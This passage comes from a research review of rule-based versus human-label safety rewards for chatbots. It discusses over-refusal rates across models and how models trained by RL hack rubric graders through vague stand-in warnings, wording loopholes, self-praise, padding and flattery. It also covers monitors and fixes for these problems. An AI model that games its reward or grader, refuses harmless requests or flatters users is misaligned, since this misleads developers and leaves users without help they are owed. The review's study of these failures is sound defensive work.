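(The swapped column headings in the paper's appendix affect three of these rows, but the two for outdated labels match the text as printed.)

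These pairs give cleaner evidence of the rule reward's effect than the main comparison, because the fine-tuning examples and preference data are the same within each pair. A rule reward can correct a faulty preference reward, but it can also weaken what the preference reward already does well. With the outdated data, adding the rule reward improved both rates and taught the model a refusal style it had never used. With the newer human labels, it greatly reduced over-refusal but lowered safety by 3 points and the share of refusals in the ideal style by about 10 points.

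The last row of the table reports a test of how much human work each method needs. Mu and colleagues cut the human safety data from roughly 23,500 rated answers, four for each training prompt, to 518, the number they had labelled by hand to tune the rule reward's grader. They describe the result as slightly worse on both safety and over-refusal, which is true compared with the full human data, where both gaps are about 4 points. Compared with the rule-reward model, the model trained on 518 answers was about as safe, but its refusal rate on allowed requests was 22 points higher, and almost none of its hard refusals were in the ideal style.

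The comparison isn't completely fair to human labels, because different people labelled the two sets and the rule reward also used a detailed written policy and thousands of synthetic answers. Still, it shows that a few hundred labels are much more useful for checking a grader than for training a reward model. A grader that can already recognise an apology needs only corrections, while a reward model has to learn the whole boundary between refusing and answering from the examples.

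### How other models compare

Being both safe and helpful is also difficult for models outside OpenAI's experiments. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both kinds of failure in 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The table shows four of its results on OR-Bench, a test made up mostly of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests given an unsafe answer |
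|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all the models, the rate of refusing harmless requests and the rate of unsafe answers were almost uncorrelated ($r = -0.03$). Airavata refused the most harmless requests of any model and still gave many unsafe answers, while Qwen did well on both. This is compatible with the trade-off that Mu and colleagues found when they changed the rule weights or the mix of prompts, because making a single model more cautious usually reduces unsafe answers but increases refusals of harmless requests. Models from different companies differ in caution and also in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Being better at telling them apart lowers both rates, so the two effects can cancel out across models.

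An average refusal rate can also hide over-refusal that affects some groups more than others. On ToxiGen, a test about hate speech, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less well from abusive content, but their figures show this clearly only for Airavata. A developer who uses rules against hateful content should check separately for over-refusal of prompts that mention particular groups, because a low overall rate wouldn't rule it out.

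The audit also affects how far we can trust the comparison between rules and human labels. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge every answer. The two judges agreed almost perfectly about over-refusal ($r = 0.99$) but much less about harm ($r = 0.36$). One judge labelled answers from Llama-3.1-8B unsafe ten times as often as the other. A human check of 50 disagreements reportedly supported one judge in 47 cases and the other in 41, which is impossible if the judges had given different labels. The check therefore doesn't settle which judge was right.

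Judges probably disagree more about harm than about refusals, because a refusal is easy to recognise while people can reasonably differ on what counts as harmful. The WildChat results fit this pattern, since the three classifiers' estimates of the helpful-only model's rate of harmful answers ranged from 14% to 31%. The rule reward's advantage on over-refusal is therefore likely to hold with a different judge. The size of its disadvantage on safety is less certain, though the disadvantage appeared with all three classifiers.

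The audit's models are fairly old and none is proprietary, but *ACTR* (2026), a paper on safety in several languages, has some newer results. On XSTest, Qwen3-8B refused 4.4% of safe requests and 77% of unsafe ones, and Gemma4-12B-it refused 4.8% and 82%. The remaining 23% and 18% aren't all failures, because a model can answer an unsafe request without giving harmful content. Careless safety training can still make a recent model refuse far too many safe requests. Qwen3 refused 52% of them after the researchers trained randomly chosen neurons for safety. When they chose the neurons with their own method, it refused only 6.4% of safe requests and 89.5% of unsafe ones.

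### Choosing between rules and human labels

The results so far concern models trained under a fixed policy. The choice between rules and human labels also depends on how often the policy changes and how closely people need to supervise training. Rules are quicker to update, but the developer has to retrain the chatbot either way.

Newer reward models may narrow this difference. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a learned reward model that takes written guidelines as input and ranks answers by how seriously they break those guidelines. A developer could in principle change the guidelines without collecting new comparisons. The model ranked answers more accurately than the alternatives tested. However, most of the test pairs came from the same procedure as its training data, so it may do less well on an unfamiliar policy.

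Human supervision is harder to compare. Mu and colleagues warn that their method shifts safety judgements from people to language models, which could magnify the models' biases. They recommend checking the grader for bias and suggest combining rules with human data. But anyone can read a written rule and object to it, whereas an annotator's unspoken habits, such as favouring a US hotline, may go unnoticed in thousands of ratings.

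| | Rule-based reward | Preference reward trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Checks each written requirement separately, but only as accurately as the grader can | Can learn precise rules from many careful, balanced examples, but gives no reason for a score |
| Coverage | Misses any harm or flaw that the rules don't name | Can penalise flaws that nobody wrote down, if examples of them appear in the data |
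| Cost of change | Edit and test the grader's instructions, then refit the weights in minutes | Relabel or replace data, rebalance it and retrain the reward model |
| Subtle quality | Poor at judging completeness, coherence and good writing | Good at these, because people recognise them without a definition |
| Human oversight | People write the rules and check a few hundred answers, and a language model judges the rest | People judge thousands of answers directly, but their habits and mistakes are hard to see |

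## How models exploit rule rewards and how to detect it

A model can hack a rule reward, raising its score without giving better answers, in three ways:

- The answer fools the grader. A rule says that advice on a painkiller must warn about overdoses. The model writes "safety always comes first", and the grader counts that as the warning.
- The answer follows the rule but defeats its purpose. A rule forbids naming private individuals, so the model writes about "the dentist who lives above the bakery on Mill Street".
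- No rule covers the harm. A user plans to stake his savings on a lottery system, and the model calls it a brilliant idea. The answer contains no disallowed content, refusal or insult.

A better grader would fix only the painkiller case. The privacy case needs a better-worded rule, and the lottery case needs a new rule.

Most experiments on this problem use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks against each answer. The experiments cover medicine, science and general instructions rather than safety policies, so applying their results to safety rules is an inference. They also use the rubric as the whole reward, without a preference reward model.

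### Weak and strong graders

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the grader marked as satisfied. They compared each grader with a panel of three much stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that played no part in training. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap grader used in some runs, agreed with the panel on only 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, used in other runs, agreed with it on 92% of both.

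With the weak grader, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. To track the gap, the team looked every 25 steps at the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

| Grader used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
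| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The stronger grader clearly helped, but roughly a fifth of the new credits were still wrong. Training a larger model didn't help. With the weak grader, versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% on medical questions and rose by about 25 points.

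A rising error rate among new credits doesn't prove that the model is getting better at fooling the grader. Suppose 60 of 100 new credits are deserved and 40 are errors. If the model then finds fewer real improvements and earns only 20 deserved credits, while the errors stay at 40, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by doctors, gives better evidence of damage. The model trained with the weak grader did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

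The wrong credits fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, a criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer implied but never stated. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related but different claim, as in the painkiller example. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these mistakes as GPT-4o-mini, in nearly the same proportions.

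This supports Mu and colleagues' practice of asking about one trait at a time, which should prevent many of the mistakes on criteria with several parts. It wouldn't help with a broad proposition such as "fully complies".

### Better scores for worse answers

Even a perfect grader can reward bad answers if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare medical answers from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when applying the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without it.

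On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight depended on whether an answer contained something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% on whether it was correct or free of something unwanted. The model learned to write longer answers that covered more of the rubric but made more false claims. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and the team trained each configuration only once.

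Overall quality still fell less with the strong grader than with the weak one. It dropped by 0.95 points on medical questions, compared with 2.26 for the weak grader, and by 0.31 points on science questions, compared with 1.65.

Safety rules, by contrast, often lean towards prohibitions, so they are likely to cause over-refusal rather than padding, as Wu and colleagues found when they left out the rules about being helpful. Soft refusals are probably more prone to padding, because a model can meet their requirements with the same stock paragraph every time.

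### What a forbidden-word rule teaches

The experiment closest to a safety rule comes from unlearning, which tries to stop a trained model from revealing particular knowledge. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) trained models to stop giving facts about one of ten famous people, including Bruce Lee and Karl Marx, but still say something useful about the wider subject. For example, a model asked about Bruce Lee's films could discuss the film industry in general.

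The simplest reward, $F$, was 1 if an answer contained none of the words and phrases on a forbidden list, and 0 otherwise. Another version also discouraged refusals:

$$R = 0.4F + 0.6NF$$

Here $N$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer isn't a refusal. With no forbidden words, an obvious refusal ($N = 0.1$) scores 0.46 and an obvious answer ($N = 1$) scores 1. Any forbidden word reduces the reward to 0. A third reward reversed the refusal term and gave credit only for refusing. The fourth used a language model with a rubric, and gave full marks only to answers that were useful on the wider subject and revealed nothing about the person.

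The table shows the median across the ten people, for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. A separate grader labelled the answers.

| Reward | Model | Useful on the wider subject | Reveals facts about the person | Refuses or avoids the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden words | 1.5B | 1.7% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Forbidden words | 7B | 95.8% | 50.0% | 18.3% |
| Forbidden words, refusals discouraged | 1.5B | 97.5% | 30.8% | 37.5% |
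| Forbidden words, refusals discouraged | 7B | 97.5% | 36.7% | 45.8% |
| Refusals rewarded | 1.5B | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Refusals rewarded | 7B | 9.2% | 6.7% | 95.0% |
| Rubric | 1.5B | 99.2% | 3.3% | 60.8% |
| Rubric | 7B | 98.3% | 1.7% | 77.5% |

The 77.5% is not a refusal rate, because one answer can have several labels and the last column includes answers that follow the rubric by steering away from the person.

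The forbidden-word rule gives a refusal and a useful general answer the same full reward, so it doesn't favour useful answers. The smaller model refused or avoided almost everything. The larger one kept answering but still revealed facts in half its answers, presumably in words that weren't on the list.

Discouraging refusals made the smaller model useful again, but the model then revealed facts in 31% of its answers instead of 1%. Some models trained this way without a warm-up recited general statements about AI policy, which the classifier didn't recognise as refusals. Rewarding refusals nearly eliminated useful answers, and for some of the people, the 7B model exploited the reward by writing short fragments that the classifier mistook for refusals.

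Only the rubric reward consistently produced useful answers that revealed little. It depended heavily on a warm-up with examples of the desired behaviour. Without this warm-up, only eight of the rubric runs learned anything, and none of those eight used the 7B model.

A standard benchmark would not have shown most of these differences. For the 3B model, all four rewards reduced how much the model appeared to remember about the person, whether it had learned to refuse or to give useful general answers. A developer has to read or classify the answers to find out which behaviour produced the score.

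### Spotting the moment when training goes wrong

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted weaknesses in a grader so that they would know exactly what to look for. They added 0.5 points to the normal rubric score whenever an answer had a certain feature:

- particular words
- a phrase wishing the user well
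- praise for itself
- a fixed format

The team trained Qwen3-4B separately with a bonus for each feature, on general instructions and on health questions. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. It began doing so between steps 68 and 478, and sooner when good answers already tended to have the feature. It took longest to exploit self-praise (460 and 478 steps), which was less common in good answers. By the same logic, if a safety grader overrates a phrase common in good refusals, such as "I understand", a model would probably learn to exploit it early. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies how to predict such exploits before training.

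Exploiting the bonus could make the model worse than it was before training. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after learning to praise itself. The damage didn't always show up on general tests. On Arena-Hard, which tests answers to difficult user requests, the model that learned to insert particular words scored almost the same as the one trained without a bonus.

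The team also built an agent that looks for reward hacking in training logs. It receives only the prompts, answers, scores and rubrics, and compares answers from early and late in training. The best version found all six cases and was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed three of the six, probably because a habit such as self-praise looks harmless until someone notices it spreading. Each of the six runs contained a single planted weakness, so these results don't measure false alarms or performance on a grader with many small faults.

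Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second grader. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the program then calculates how likely the same model would be to write them without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average per token of}\;\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi(y\mid x,\text{rubric})\big]$$

$\Delta$ is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to give the same answers without the rubric as it would with it. With the weak grader, $\Delta$ stopped improving partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, although the training score kept rising. A developer could use that as a signal to stop training. However, $\Delta$ measures how well the model has learned the rubric, so it can't be used to detect faults in the rubric itself.

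### Harms that no single answer reveals

Sparrow's higher score on the Winogender test was one sign of a bias that rules applied to single conversations can miss. DeepMind also tested the chatbot with BBQ, a set of questions about short scenes with people from different groups. Some of the questions are ambiguous. For example, if a scene only mentions a young man and an old man outside a shop, the right answer to "Which of them is bad with computers?" is "I don't know".

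BBQ's bias score for ambiguous questions is

$$s = (1-a)(2q-1)$$

where $a$ is the share of "I don't know" answers and $q$ is the share of the other answers that fit the stereotype. Sparrow's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning. It rose in 10 of the 11 categories, with larger increases for age, disability and physical appearance.

DeepMind attributes much of the increase to the model saying "I don't know" less often. For example, if the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 80% to 60% while the share of other answers that fit the stereotype stayed at 62.5%, the score would double from 0.05 to 0.10. The model may say "I don't know" less often because people prefer definite answers, but the test doesn't separate the effects of the preference and rule rewards.

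Training also left some biases in place. Winobias tests whether a model links pronouns to the right person. On its harder questions, both the original chatbot and the trained one scored about 36 percentage points higher when the correct answer fitted a stereotype.

To find patterns like these, developers have to compare many answers to matched questions about different groups.

### Dropping and repairing rules

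In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random part of each rubric at every training step. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing on steps where that criterion is missing. All answers to a prompt at a given step share the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

The table shows scores for an 8B model on questions outside its training data, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an independent grader. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

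| Criteria dropped | Medical, best | Medical, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout requires no extra grading and barely changed the training score, but it mainly slows the decline. With half the criteria dropped, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. On medical questions, the best scores were nearly equal, so stopping at the right step would have worked about as well. Late in training, dropping 60% of the medical criteria gave a score half a point lower than dropping none. For smaller models, the gains from dropping 30% or 50% ranged from nothing to 5.3 points. The team trained each setting only once.

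Randomly removing criteria has less effect when several cover the same requirement. If three such criteria each have a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, and it further improved the late scores in both subjects at every model size.

Rule dropout makes it harder for a model to fool the grader in the same way at every step, or to keep satisfying one rule's wording but not its intent, but it can't make up for a missing rule. Safety rules would need care, because a violation goes unpunished whenever its rule is dropped. In a weighted sum like Mu and colleagues', dropping half the propositions would roughly halve the average rule reward while the preference score stayed the same. A sensible compromise would be to apply the rule on disallowed content at every step and drop only style rules, but the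 medical and science experiments don't test this.

RubricArmor, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe, repairs the rubric before training starts. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the rubric checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that puts Paris in Asia would get full marks. The system looks for such gaps in up to seven rounds:

1. An attacker model writes a bad answer that satisfies every criterion.
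2. A separate model confirms that the answer has a serious defect.
3. A repair model revises the rubric.
4. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails a criterion and a reviewer model approves the new wording.

The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Average accuracy rose from 70.1% to 77.1%, with hardly any increase in the number of criteria. The gain was smaller on safety questions, from 89.9% to 91.6%. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers, average accuracy reached just 71.7%.

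Models trained on the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics. They also led on every measure that adjusted for length or formatting, which the team calls indirect evidence of less reward hacking.

This method addresses badly worded or missing rules if the attacker finds the gap and the second model recognises the defect. It helps less when a grader misreads a good rule, although weaker graders also benefited from the clearer criteria. Each rubric needs several rounds of language model calls, once, before training. A safety policy applies the same rules to thousands of prompts, so repairing it should take far fewer calls per prompt than repairing a separate rubric for each question.

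### Held-out graders and human audits

A grader that isn't used in training can catch answers that exploit the training grader's errors. But if it applies the same rules, it will approve answers that exploit a badly written rule. It has to judge without the rules, as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel did, to find those answers and harms that no rule covers.

The independent grader in the Rubric Dropout experiments cost 20 times as much per token as the training grader, so the team used it only every 20 steps. If training requires 1,000 judgements per step, the training grader makes 20,000 between checks. Checking 1,000 answers with the independent grader would then double the cost of grading, and checking 300 would raise it by 30%.

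Human auditors can find all three kinds of failure, because people can notice a harm that nobody has written down. The studies of these remedies don't estimate the cost of audits, but the amount of reading depends on how rare the problem is. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, auditors would have to read about 300 randomly chosen answers if it affects 1% of answers, and about 3,000 if it affects 0.1%. They could probably read fewer by focusing on answers that have unusually high rule scores or that two graders disagree on. Reading answers one by one would still miss a bias like Sparrow's.

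People also disagree with one another. The members of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel matched human experts with F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3, which is within the range of agreement between experts. An audit is therefore better for finding clear failures than for settling borderline cases.

### Weaknesses shared with preference reward models

Learned preference reward models have the same problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimising a learned reward raises real quality at first and then lowers it. Yang, Guo and colleagues cite this result and saw the same pattern in their medical run without dropout. The independent grader's score peaked near step 240 and then fell, while the training grader's score climbed to 72%.

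Both kinds of reward are imperfect measures of quality that stay fixed while the model changes, and both can overrate superficial features such as length. A KL penalty doesn't remove the incentive to exploit them. Balbastre and colleagues used a KL penalty with $\beta$ at 0.04, and their models still found shortcuts.

Rule rewards are easier to diagnose than preference reward models. Mahmoud and colleagues could sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause because each one belonged to a particular criterion. A preference reward model gives only a single number, so its errors can't be sorted this way. A developer can also repair a rule by rewording it, whereas common remedies for preference reward models, such as combining several of them, require training and running extra networks.

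Adding a preference reward model might have limited the loss of conciseness and relevance in the rubric experiments, because such models can penalise flaws that the rubric doesn't list. It wouldn't help with flaws that both rewards miss. Flattery, for example, can please annotators without breaking any written rule, so both scores could rise as the model learns to flatter.
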